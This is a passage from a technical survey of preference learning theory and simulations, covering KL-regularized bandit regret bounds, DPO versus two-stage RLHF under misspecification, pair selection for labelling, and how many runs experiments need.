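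Wu and colleagues use a general form of this fact, in which the gap is at most η times the average squared error of the estimated reward, where η = 1/β. The squared error falls as 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is close to log T, so regret is of order log T. Going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.7. Offline, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε², so making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as much data rather than a hundred times as much.

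The argument needs another step because the learner's data come from earlier policies, but its estimate must be accurate for the actions its next policy will choose. Wu and colleagues supply this step by bounding how far policies can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each action between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its reference probability. With η = 1 and six actions that are equally likely under the reference policy, every candidate policy chooses each action at least 6% of the time. The learner can therefore use greedy sampling, which means acting on its current best estimate without a bonus for uncertainty, and still keep testing every action. Without the penalty, the best policy may give all but one action a probability of zero.

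Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short version of the proof for a learner that observes rewards directly, and extend the result to comparisons:

1. The gap in round t is at most η times the squared error of the current estimate, averaged over the actions of a policy between the learner's and the best one.
2. The squared error of that estimate, summed over all the earlier policies, stays below a multiple of log T, so its average over those t − 1 policies is of order 1/t, apart from the logarithm. Any two candidate policies differ by a factor of at most exp(2η), so the error under the policy in step 1 is at most exp(2η) times this average.
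3. Adding up 1/t over the rounds gives log T.

Strictly, the logarithm in step 2 makes the total (log T)², and many bounds that researchers describe as logarithmic have a similar extra factor.

Wu and colleagues prove the same rates for general pairwise oracles, where earlier work had achieved only √T and 1/ε². That proof is harder because the gap depends on a policy's strongest opponent, which changes with the policy. Lee and colleagues show that the fast rate doesn't require the KL divergence. Any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola) gives a gap bounded by the squared error in their model.

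A KL penalty improves the order of the regret only if it is strong enough for the amount of data. For K actions, T rounds and directly observed rewards, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) place the threshold at about η = √(T/K) in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is η = 32, or β = 0.03. With a weaker penalty, the regret is of order √(KT), the same as with no penalty. The paper's lower bounds nearly match its upper bounds on both sides of the threshold.

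Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find a similar change offline, again for direct rewards. If β stays fixed as n grows, the worst-case gap should fall as 1/√n at first and as 1/n later. On a log-log plot, the slope would steepen from −1/2 to −1.

Fast rates also apply only to the penalised objective. In the example with rewards 2 and 1 and β = 1, the policy that is best under that objective still chooses the worse action 27% of the time. It loses an average of 0.27 in plain reward per round, so its ordinary regret grows in proportion to T. Papers differ in which kind of regret they report, so an experimenter should check which one a plot shows.

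### Costs hidden in the rates

Bounds stated as "order log T" leave out multipliers that can be enormous. In their main theorem for general preferences, Wu and colleagues give the dependence on η only loosely, but Wang and colleagues traced the full expression in the appendix. The table shows the multipliers for several bounds at two penalty strengths. Some bounds also contain the eluder dimension, which measures how many times in a row a new observation can differ from the predictions of a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones.

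| Bound | Multiplier | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, general preferences, with eluder dimension | η exp(3η) + η³ exp(9η) | 8,100 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Wang and colleagues, general preferences, with eluder dimension | η exp(η) | 2.7 | 740 |
| Wang and colleagues, general preferences, without eluder dimension | η exp(3η) | 20 | 16 million |
| Wang and colleagues, Bradley-Terry, without eluder dimension | η exp(2η) | 7.4 | 110,000 |
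| Cen and colleagues, Bradley-Terry, optimistic, √T | exp(2C + C/β), with reward weights of length at most C = 1 | 20 | 1,100 |

The first three rows describe the same algorithm on the same problem. A better proof reduced the multiplier from 8,100 to 2.7 at β = 1, so the larger figure reflected the method of proof, not the algorithm's behaviour. For the same reason, comparing two bounds gives only weak evidence about which algorithm is better. Wang and colleagues find that greedy sampling has the smaller bound when exp(2η) · log T is below the eluder dimension, and an optimistic method does otherwise. With 10,000 rounds and an eluder dimension of 100, the two bounds cross at about β = 0.84, but the algorithms' actual performance could cross at a different β.

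One can avoid the exponential by assuming more about the data. Lee and colleagues replace it with a constant that measures how widely an exploration policy varies the features. Their bound changes smoothly to √T as the penalty weakens, but it grows with at least the fourth power of the number of features.

Offline bounds also contain a coverage coefficient. Wu and colleagues define it as the largest ratio, over all pairs of actions, between the pair's probability under the reference policy and its probability in the data. When the data come from the reference policy, the coefficient is about 1. Suppose the reference policy chooses six actions equally often, but one of them fills each position in the dataset's pairs only 1% of the time. Pairing that action with itself gives a ratio of ((1/6)/0.01)², or about 278, which multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by 278. Comparing an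 action with itself provides no information, so the coefficient overstates the difficulty here. If an action never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee.

The coverage coefficient can add to the number of comparisons needed instead of multiplying it. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) describes a two-stage scheme. The first batch of data is proportional in size to the coverage coefficient and brings the reward error below 1/η everywhere. A policy based on that estimate is then close enough to the best one to collect the remaining data, which is of order η/ε in size regardless of coverage. With η = 1, a coverage coefficient of 100 and a target gap ε of 0.01, the total is of order 100 + 100 instead of 100 × 100.

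All these guarantees assume that the learner's model class contains the ground truth. Wu and colleagues take a finite list of N candidate rules that includes the true one. Their bounds depend on N only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles that term. If the true rule is missing from the list, the theorems no longer apply. Such misspecification can also change whether DPO or two-stage RLHF needs fewer comparisons.

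### What a simulation can add

The constants in a theorem are usually too loose to plan an experiment with. One example has two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, a uniform reference policy, β = 1, and a learner with 1,000 candidate reward functions. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, Wu and colleagues' offline theorem for Bradley-Terry raters requires about 119,000 comparisons, and their theorem for general preferences requires about 95 million. The standard-error formula suggests that about 190 comparisons of A with B are enough, or 380 if the program draws both actions at random, because half of those comparisons pair an action with itself. The untrained reference policy is always within 0.12 of the best in this problem, but the Bradley-Terry theorem requires about 10,000 comparisons to guarantee a gap that small.

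The standard-error formula is an approximation for large samples. When the true difference is 4, the worse action wins fewer than two of 100 comparisons on average. In about 16% of repetitions it wins none, and the estimated difference is then infinite unless the learner caps it. Repeated simulation shows the whole spread of results at such sample sizes.

Theorems also usually assume that the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood estimate and the exact best policy for it. Lee and colleagues note that this requirement makes Wu and colleagues' method computationally intractable for their own preference model. In their simulations, Cen and colleagues optimised only approximately, with 20 steps of a gradient method after each online round and 1,000 steps offline. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from unfinished optimisation rather than too few comparisons. An experimenter can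 separate the two by training again on the same labels with more steps. Bandit simulations in which the learner's model is correct are the most direct test of the theoretical rates.

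## Bandit simulations in which the learner's model is correct

When the learner can represent the true rule, bias should disappear and algorithms should differ only in sample efficiency. Measuring sample efficiency takes the least computation on bandit problems with a few actions. Much of the work on these problems compares greedy sampling with optimistic exploration.

### Greedy sampling and optimism

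Wu and colleagues compared a greedy learner with an optimistic one on their six-action problem with a penalty of β = 1. Under the Bradley-Terry rater, the optimistic learner adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward before computing its policy, and otherwise works like the greedy one. The bonus is the uncertainty about how the action compares with an average action of the reference policy, multiplied by a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5. A coefficient of 0 gives greedy sampling. Both learners draw the second action in each pair from the reference policy.

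Under the general oracle, an earlier optimistic method searches for a second policy whose results against the first are most uncertain. Wu and colleagues found this too hard to compute and used a tournament instead. The learner draws the first action from its current policy, then draws one or three candidates from the same policy and uses the best as the second action.

In both versions, the greedy and optimistic learners' regret grew at nearly the same rate, though the greedy learner's total was slightly higher late in the run. Wu and colleagues take the similar rates as support for their theorem and attribute the small difference in totals to the larger constant in greedy sampling's regret bound.

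The bonuses were so small, though, that the curves were likely to be nearly equal in any case. With the Bradley-Terry problem's 25 unknown weights, the average bonus after 1,000 rounds would be roughly 0.03 with the lower coefficient and 0.06 with the higher one. Adding 0.06 to an action's reward raises its odds by 6% when β = 1, while a typical true difference of 1.2, on the scale of the printed formula, more than triples them.

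The general version is an even weaker test. A tournament with one candidate involves no selection, so it differs from greedy sampling only by drawing the second action from the current policy instead of the reference policy. Those two policies should also be almost the same, because most win probabilities are close to 50%. If the reference policy is uniform, a learner that ignored every label and kept that policy would have a gap of only about 0.00005 per round, or 0.05 over 1,000 rounds. Any regret above that comes from following noise in the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry rater, the same learner would have a gap of about 0.3 per round, or 300 in total.

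Wu and colleagues also ran greedy sampling with β reduced to 1/2 and 1/3, and it converged each time. Deliberate exploration should matter more when the penalty is weaker, but they did not run the optimistic methods at those settings. The practical case for greedy sampling is stronger than the statistical one. Greedy sampling has no bonus to compute or tune, and the method it replaces under the general oracle required too much computation to run even with six actions.

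### A simulation in which optimism pays later

Cen and colleagues found a clearer trade-off. Their optimistic learner had slightly higher regret than a plain maximum-likelihood learner for the first 100 rounds (500 comparisons), but lower regret in the long run if they chose the strength of the optimism well.

Their method adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the policy's probability on actions drawn from a fixed calibration policy, rather than giving each action a separate bonus. In these experiments the calibration policy is the reference policy, so the optimism term pushes the learner further from the reference. Early on, the learner moves before it has enough labels to tell which direction is right, which would explain why it does worse at first. Later, the push can help it move away from a mistaken early estimate.

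For offline data, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the term, which pulls the policy towards the reference. This pessimistic learner had a consistently smaller gap than maximum likelihood at every dataset size they tried. The advantage is easy to explain when data are scarce. In the ten-armed problem, the untrained reference policy has a gap of about 0.04. The large-sample formula for standard errors, extended to ten arms, gives the maximum-likelihood policy an average gap of about 9/n after n comparisons. Maximum likelihood would therefore need around 250 comparisons to overtake the reference, and until then a pull towards the reference limits how much worse the learner does.

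In both papers' online experiments, the optimistic learner finishes with lower regret. The papers differ on the size of this advantage and on how much optimism hurts early performance. Penalty strength cannot fully explain the difference, because Cen and colleagues used β = 1 for their ten-armed problem, as Wu and colleagues did.

The scale of the rewards also matters, because the best policy depends on reward divided by β. With the formula as printed, rewards in Wu and colleagues' problem have a standard deviation of about 0.87 across actions, compared with 0.29 for the ten arms. The penalty is therefore effectively three times weaker in their problem, which should have made exploration more valuable there. If their code rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1, the reference policy's gap would be only about 0.0005, and all the learners would have been nearly indistinguishable.

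I think the baseline is the most likely cause. The maximum-likelihood learner in Cen and colleagues' experiment draws both actions from its current policy. If a good arm loses its first few comparisons, its estimated reward falls, the learner chooses it less often, and the mistake takes longer to correct. Wu and colleagues' greedy learner avoids this problem by drawing its second action from the reference policy.

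Their definition of regret also leaves out that exploration, because it scores only the policy that supplies the first action. If a chatbot showed both responses to its users, half of the responses would come from the old model, whose gap never shrinks. Averaging the two gaps would add about 0.15 per round under the Bradley-Terry rater, and regret would grow in proportion to T instead of log T. Cen and colleagues score the policy that supplies both actions, so their regret includes all of their learners' exploration.

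Neither paper isolates this cause. An experimenter could isolate it by running four learners on the same problem, one for each combination of optimism (with or without) and source of the second action (the reference policy or the current policy).

### Choosing which pairs to label

An offline learner cannot explore, but its designer can still decide which pairs to send to the raters. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the observation that generating another response costs much less than labelling one. They propose generating many responses to each prompt and labelling only the most informative pairs. For a policy trained with DPO on n labels, they prove that the suboptimality gap is at most a constant times

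(1/n) · tr(I Σ⁻¹)

once n is large enough. The matrix Σ records how much the compared pairs vary in each direction of the model's parameters. The matrix I, the Fisher information of the best policy, records how strongly its probabilities respond to a change in each direction. The trace, tr, adds up the ratio of importance to coverage over all directions. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for any method that learns from those pairs, so a better learning algorithm can improve only the constant.

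When the policy is a list of probabilities, the trace is the uncertainty about the reward difference between each pair of responses, weighted by the product of their probabilities and summed over all pairs. The table compares the design that minimises the trace with two simpler ones, for a policy that gives two common responses a probability of 49% each and two rare ones 1% each. Reference-weighted sampling draws two different responses according to their probabilities.

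| Design | Share of labels: common against common | Common against rare | Rare against rare | Labels needed for the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum trace | 67% | 30% | 3% | 1 |
| Uniform over pairs | 17% | 67% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Reference-weighted | 94% | 6% | 0.02% | 2.1 |

Reference-weighted sampling does worst because it seldom samples the rare responses. They matter little while their probabilities stay at 1%, but if the learner overestimates a rare response's reward by 3 and β = 1, it raises that response's probability to 17%.

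The best design depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. Han and colleagues use the reference policy in place of the best policy when they compute the trace, and prove that this makes the design only slightly worse if the two policies are close. In a simulation, the experimenter can measure how much worse it is, because they can also compute the design from the true reward.

The simplest test used a single list of responses, a reference policy that was far from uniform, and true rewards that were close together. The substitute design and the design based on the truth had small, nearly identical gaps. Uniform sampling improved with more labels but remained behind both, and reference-weighted sampling barely improved. The methods ranked similarly in a second test with contexts and linear features, although uniform sampling fell behind mainly at small label budgets.

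This matters for other offline simulations because many of them, including those by Cen and colleagues, draw both actions from the reference policy. A learner may look inefficient on such data only because the pairs are uninformative.

Han and colleagues then compared their design with two published methods on 200 prompts, each with 16 candidate responses (120 possible pairs). Dope, a 2024 method, chooses comparisons that help to rank the items accurately. ActiveDPO, from 2025, chooses them using the reward implied by the current model. The new design had the smallest average gap at every budget, 4% to 44% below Dope's and 58% to 61% below ActiveDPO's. If the gap is inversely proportional to the number of labels, as the theorem suggests, Dope would need between 1.04 and 1.8 times as many labels to match the new design, and ActiveDPO about 2.5 times as many.

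The comparison is somewhat unfair to ActiveDPO because it had to select the whole dataset in one batch, whereas it normally chooses new pairs after learning from earlier ones. The one-list test also suited the trace criterion, which does not account for how noisy each pair's labels are. This omission hardly matters when rewards are close together, but with widely spaced rewards the criterion could use too many labels on lopsided pairs, which are less informative.

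### Convergence under a constraint

The effects of too few comparisons and of unfinished optimisation are easiest to separate in Latham and Moharrami's problem, where the policy must keep a protected group's average reward above a set minimum.

Their algorithm first estimates both groups' rewards. It starts with a weight λ of zero on the protected group's reward, computes the best policy for that weight, and checks the group's estimated reward. If the reward is below the floor, the algorithm raises λ in proportion to the shortfall and repeats. After T steps, the true shortfall is at most

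ε + LR/(T + 1)

where ε bounds the error in the protected group's estimated reward, R is the largest weight allowed, and L is a smoothness constant no greater than B²/β when the weight vectors have length at most B. More comparisons reduce ε, while more steps reduce only the second term.

For the synthetic data, Latham and Moharrami use the basic step size β/B². With weight vectors of length one and β = 0.05, the step size is 0.05 and L is at most 20. If R is 5, the second term falls to 0.1 after 1,000 steps. They also give a version that halves the range of possible weights at each step, so 20 steps narrow it by a factor of about a million.

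The basic step works much less well in their other experiment, which uses human labels for the safety and helpfulness of chatbot responses. There the longest fitted weight vector has a length of about 116 and β is 0.3, so the step would be about 0.00002. With the shortfall starting at 0.24, λ could rise to only about 0.005 after 1,000 such steps. Latham and Moharrami therefore used a larger, adaptive step that their theorem does not cover, and the estimated shortfall on the training data fell to 0.0006.

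That result shows that the optimisation worked, but it does not measure ε, because the policy was trained and scored on the same estimated rewards. With synthetic data, the experimenter can score the policy on the true rewards and see both terms. The scoring should include the shortfall as well as the gap, since a policy that breaks the constraint can have a higher value than the best policy that respects it.

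A floor also slows learning. In Latham and Moharrami's bound, errors in the favoured group's reward are squared, so their contribution to the gap falls as 1/n. Errors in the protected group's reward enter linearly, so their contribution falls only as 1/√n. When the floor affects the choice of policy, the slower rate may dominate.

### Response times as extra information

A learner may also need fewer comparisons if each one reveals more than which option won. People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to estimate how much better the winner is.

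Some raters are faster than others, so the method uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. Suppose a rater takes one second to prefer A to B and three seconds to prefer C to D. The method ranks the first reward difference above the second, and both above zero. It then fits the rewards with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two items. This ranking has a probability of 49% if the estimated differences are 2 and 1, but only 22% if they are 1 and 2. Under ordinary Bradley-Terry, both sets of estimates fit equally well, because they give the observed choices the same overall probability.

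Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with two kinds of simulated rater. One chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, and a separate formula turns the reward difference into a response time. The other follows a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options accumulates in a random walk until it reaches one of two thresholds. A larger reward difference makes the walk drift faster, so the choice is quicker and more reliable. The researchers set each rater to make errors about 8% of the time, and added a third condition without noise. Each simulated group of raters also responded at its own speed.

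Across 100 runs per condition, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry learner to predict preferences and estimate reward differences equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues evaluated the estimates by correlating the estimated sizes of the reward differences with the true sizes across pairs of items. The advantage was largest without noise and smallest under the drift-diffusion model, which had the noisiest response times.

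In the simplest drift-diffusion model, the probability of each choice is still a logistic function of the reward difference. The second rater therefore mainly tests whether the method can handle a different pattern of response times, rather than a different choice rule.

In a control experiment, shuffling the response times made the method considerably worse, so the gain came from the times themselves and not just from the new loss function. A competing method that predicted response times from an assumed formula did worse than a method that ignored them, because it did not allow for differences in speed between groups of comparisons. When Kaufmann and colleagues put all the comparisons in a single group, their method kept only a slight advantage.

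The experimenters programmed all of these simulated raters to answer faster when their preference is stronger. On MultiPref, a dataset of human judgements of chatbot responses, the response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the raters' other tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured the connection. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better sign of preference strength. A learner that used it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the Bradley-Terry learner's final score on a separate benchmark.

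### How many runs, and on how many problems

A difference between two regret curves is hard to interpret without knowing how much each curve varies from run to run. Wu and colleagues ran each method only five times, independently. With five runs, a standard 95% test detects a difference only if the average regrets differ by at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation of regret across single runs. The small excess regret of greedy sampling could therefore be due to chance, and the experiments could have missed a moderate advantage for either method. With the 50 runs of Cen and colleagues, the threshold is about 0.4 standard deviations.

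An experimenter can compare methods more precisely with few runs by giving every method the same ground truth, contexts and random numbers in each run, and analysing the differences between methods within runs. If the methods' results have a correlation of 0.9 across runs, five runs are enough to detect a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations.

Repeating a run with new labels does not show how results vary between problems. In the ten-armed bandit, the best arm leads the second-best by 0.09 on average, but the lead is below 0.01 in about one draw in ten and above 0.2 in another one in ten. The number of comparisons needed to identify the best arm is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so it can differ by a factor of 400 between such draws. Averaging 1,000 runs on an easy draw would measure performance on that draw precisely but give almost no information about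 the hard ones.

Suppose method A's advantage over method B has a standard deviation of 10 from one truth to another, and a further 10 from one run to the next on the same truth. An experimenter with a budget of 100 runs could divide them in several ways:

| Number of truths | Runs on each | Standard error of the average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.4 |

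In the first row, the spread of the 100 runs would give a standard error of only 1, because it doesn't include the variation between truths. It is usually best to draw a new truth for every run and test all the methods being compared on that same truth. Han and colleagues divided their runs as in the second row when they compared their method with Dope and ActiveDPO, and they calculated their error bars across the five problems. Wu and colleagues do not say whether their five repeats used new truths, so the standard deviations they plot may leave out the variation between truths.

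Tuning can also create a false advantage. Cen and colleagues attribute the long-run benefit of optimism to "an appropriate choice" of its strength, a setting the maximum-likelihood learner lacks. If an experimenter independently estimates the performance of five equally good settings and reports the best average, that average will be about 1.2 standard errors too favourable. Choosing the setting on one set of problems and reporting results on another removes this false advantage.

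*Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) separates tuning from testing in this way. It studies whether a learner would make the same comparisons if someone repeated the experiment with new raters. Two runs share the algorithm's internal random numbers but receive independent labels, and the probability that they choose the same pair in every round must be at least 1 − ρ.

Their algorithms compare each option with random opponents and drop options with low average win rates. To make two runs likely to make the same choices, the algorithms round the win rates to a grid whose position is chosen at random and shared by both runs. If the runs estimate 53.1% and 53.4% and the grid points are 2 percentage points apart, the estimates round to different values only 15% of the time. More precise estimates reduce that risk but require more comparisons.

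The theoretical settings are far too cautious to use in a simulation. With five options, ρ = 0.2 and six million rounds, the formula for the faster of Deb and colleagues' two main algorithms requires more than 20 billion comparisons per option to guarantee win-rate estimates accurate to within 5 percentage points. The team therefore tuned the width of the confidence intervals on validation problems and reported results on 30 separate test problems, all with Bradley-Terry raters.

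On the test problems, more than 80% of the paired runs agreed from start to finish, as the target required. Beat-the-Mean, the standard algorithm on which the new ones build, produced no pairs that agreed throughout. In another experiment, with a language model as the rater and a target of 75%, 79.5% of the faster algorithm's paired runs agreed, compared with 29% when Deb and colleagues removed the rounding.

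The theorem's guarantee does not hold when the widths are tuned, so the evidence for agreement at these settings comes from the test problems. The theorem requires agreement at least 80% of the time on every problem, but the reported figure for the Bradley-Terry raters combines all 30 problems, so an algorithm can meet the target overall and still miss it on some of them. For example, an algorithm that agreed in 90% of runs on 25 problems and 50% on the other five would have a combined rate of 83%.

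## Simulations in which the learner's model is wrong

When the learner's model cannot represent the true preferences, some bias remains even with unlimited data. The choice of pairs then affects which policy the learner approaches, whereas with a correct model it affects how quickly the learner approaches the best policy.

### Three responses and one parameter

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. One prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter t and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^t, e^−t and 1. The reference policy is the uniform policy at t = 0, which has an expected reward of 2.00. Raising t shifts probability towards response 1, and lowering it shifts probability towards response 2, which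 has the highest reward.

DPO treats β times the logarithm of each response's probability ratio as that response's reward. Apart from a constant, the implied rewards here are βt, −βt and 0. The implied reward of response 3 is therefore always halfway between the other two, but its true reward is the lowest of the three, so no value of t can fit all the true differences.

Suppose β = 1 and the dataset contains unlimited Bradley-Terry labels for only one pair. DPO then makes the implied reward difference for that pair equal to the true difference. If the pair is responses 1 and 3, response 1 is better by 1 and the implied difference is t, so DPO ends at t = 1. If the pair is responses 1 and 2, response 1 is worse by 1 and the implied difference is 2t, so DPO ends at t = −0.5. If the pair is responses 2 and 3, response 2 is better by 2 and the implied difference is −t, so DPO ends at t = −2.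 The last column of the table subtracts the KL penalty from the expected reward.

| Pairs in the dataset | t | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward | Value after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Only 1 and 3 | 1 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −2 | 2%, 87%, 12% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
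| Best policy of this form | −1.0 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

Training on responses 1 and 3 alone makes the policy worse than when it started. Yet the model predicts the win probability of that pair perfectly, so testing it on more labels for the same pair would not reveal the problem. Training on responses 2 and 3 gives the highest expected reward but moves the policy further from the reference than is optimal given the penalty.

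Two-stage RLHF would also struggle with a single pair, since comparisons of responses 1 and 3 contain no information about response 2. The methods differ once the dataset includes all three pairs. A reward model with a separate score for each response then recovers every difference, and two-stage RLHF reaches the last row of the table whatever the proportions of the pairs. DPO has to compromise. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it minimises

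Σ nᵢⱼ · KL(pᵢⱼ ‖ qᵢⱼ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons of responses i and j, pᵢⱼ is the true probability that i wins, and qᵢⱼ is the probability that the policy implies. This is a projection. DPO finds the closest rule that the policy class can represent, and the most frequent pairs count most towards closeness.

Gopalan and colleagues find that DPO ends at t = 0.40, with an expected reward of 1.90, when the data contain 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each of the other two pairs. With ten comparisons of each pair, it ends at t = −0.43, with an expected reward of 2.17. (The expected rewards they report are 1 lower because they subtract 1 from every reward.) If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction whenever more than about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3.

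These results use exact win probabilities. With 60 sampled labels in the unbalanced proportions, t would vary by about 0.2 between repetitions, so a few runs would move in the right direction by luck. With 6,000 labels, t would vary by 0.02, and almost every run would move in the wrong direction.

Drawing both responses from the uniform reference policy would produce balanced counts on average, so the reversal requires choosing pairs another way, such as by looking for informative ones. Choosing informative pairs reduced the number of labels needed in the earlier bandit tests, but those tests used a correct model. If the model is wrong, choosing pairs this way could add bias.

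### Correcting the bias with extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, would not change which policy is best. To check this for a given parameter, one multiplies each response's offset by its reference probability and by the rate at which its log-probability changes with the parameter. The products must add up to zero.

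In the example, a small increase in t from zero raises the log-probability of response 1, lowers that of response 2 by the same amount and leaves that of response 3 unchanged. The offsets for responses 1 and 2 must therefore be equal, but the offset for response 3 can take any value. This third offset can account for the low reward that the policy class cannot represent, and only the difference between responses 1 and 2 determines t. AuxDPO ends at t = −0.5 whatever the proportions of the three pairs.

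The bandit test results match this calculation. AuxDPO reached t = −0.50 and an expected reward of 2.20 with both sets of counts. Gopalan and colleagues also tested DPOP, which penalises any fall in the probability of a preferred response, and IPO, which fits the policy to a bounded target. With the unbalanced counts, both moved t in the wrong direction, to 0.10. With the balanced counts, IPO moved t in the right direction, but only to −0.10.

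AuxDPO does not remove all the bias. It falls short of the best policy, which has t = −1.0 and an expected reward of 2.42. Its restriction on the offsets relies on an approximation that is accurate only when a large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy. With β = 5, AuxDPO would end at t = −0.10, close to the best value of −0.11, but with β = 1 it moves only half as far as it should. The loss is small in this example, 0.03 after the penalty, but a test that compared AuxDPO only with other algorithms would not have detected it.

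### Labels that no reward could produce

A reward model has the same problem as DPO's policy if the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting the formula to any preference data also gives a weighted projection. The learner finds the closest win probabilities that a reward can produce, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

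They also identify a way to collect data that guarantees a Bradley-Terry rule. If a program draws the winning response from one distribution and the losing response independently from another, the correct reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, a response that the first distribution produces twice as often as the second has a reward of log 2, or about 0.7. Pairing the outputs of a strong and a weak model would satisfy this condition. Editing a bad response to make a good one could violate it, because the winner then depends on the loser.

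Pukdee and colleagues built two simulated raters for 16 items to test the projection result. One followed the Bradley-Terry formula. They designed the other to violate the formula, but with the same reward in its closest Bradley-Terry rule. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned reward fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with the first rater and from 0.25 to 0.07 with the second. The average error in the win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the first rater, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points with the second. An experimenter who checked only the learned reward would have missed this difference. The second rater's figure was still falling slowly at the end, so the bias may be somewhat below 6.6 points.

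Labels without any noise also violate the formula, and the fitted reward differences then grow without limit. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) examined this case in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. With two actions, a uniform reference policy and a rater who always prefers the first action, DPO ends up always choosing that action for every β, so the penalty has no effect on the final policy.

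Their alternative, IPO, gives the log-odds of the first action a finite target, (win probability − 1/2)/β. The resulting policy chooses the first action 62% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 0.1. The same difference appeared when they trained policies on small datasets with three actions in a consistent order. IPO fixes this problem but is still vulnerable to unbalanced pair counts, as the three-response example shows.

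The distinction between fixed and sampled labels also matters for a recent claim about DPO and two-stage RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods have equivalent objectives only if the best policy under the KL penalty gives the preferred response a higher probability in every pair. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the wrong response. For example, if β = 1 and A's reward is higher than B's by 1, but the reference policy favours B by 20 to 1, then the best policy still favours B by about 7 to 1.

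Whether DPO reaches that policy depends on the labels. If a Bradley-Terry rater labels the pair many times, A wins 73% of the comparisons, and DPO's loss is lowest when the policy favours B by those 7-to-1 odds. DPO and two-stage RLHF then reach the same policy even though the condition fails. If the dataset contains only the fixed label "A is better", DPO keeps raising A's probability, and would do so even if the condition held. The condition therefore shows whether the best policy ranks a pair in the same order as the label, but not whether the two methods reach the same policy.

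### When the reward model or the policy is too small

Shi and colleagues work out which method does better when the learner cannot represent the true reward, the best policy or both. They assume unlimited Bradley-Terry data and exact optimisation, and score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the truth** | Both methods find the best policy | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
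| **Reward class is too small** | DPO is at least as good as two-stage RLHF | Equal if both classes can represent the same rewards; if one can represent more, either method can win |

The method with the more useful fitted reward performs better throughout the table, because each method ends with the best available policy for the reward it has fitted.

For a small policy class, Shi and colleagues use a construction that includes Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy, but with equal rewards for responses 1 and 2 and a reward of 0 for response 3. Comparisons of responses 1 and 3 push t up, and comparisons of responses 2 and 3 push it down by the same amount, so DPO stays at the uniform policy however large the reward. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, that policy has a value of 0.67. Two-stage RLHF learns the true rewards and picks one of the good responses almost every time, which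 gives a value of 0.89. An unrestricted policy could reach 0.96.

The result reverses when the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. If the reward model has to score response 3 halfway between the other two, it learns the same score for all three responses. Two-stage RLHF then stays at 0.67 even with an unrestricted policy, whereas DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches 0.96.

Online DPO, which draws new pairs as the policy changes, can change the weights in the projection but cannot enlarge the policy class. Shi and colleagues show that when the reward and policy classes can represent the same rewards, online DPO can beat both standard methods by concentrating comparisons on responses the policy generates. They prove that when only the policy class is too small, online DPO can do worse than two-stage RLHF.

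That second result holds even for the sampler PILAF, which draws a pair more often when the policy implies a lopsided win probability. This compensates for how little information the labels for such pairs contain, and makes online DPO's training steps approximate those of the penalised objective. The approximation is good only when the implied reward differences are close to the true ones, and a policy class that is too small may never get that close.

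### How many comparisons a complicated policy needs

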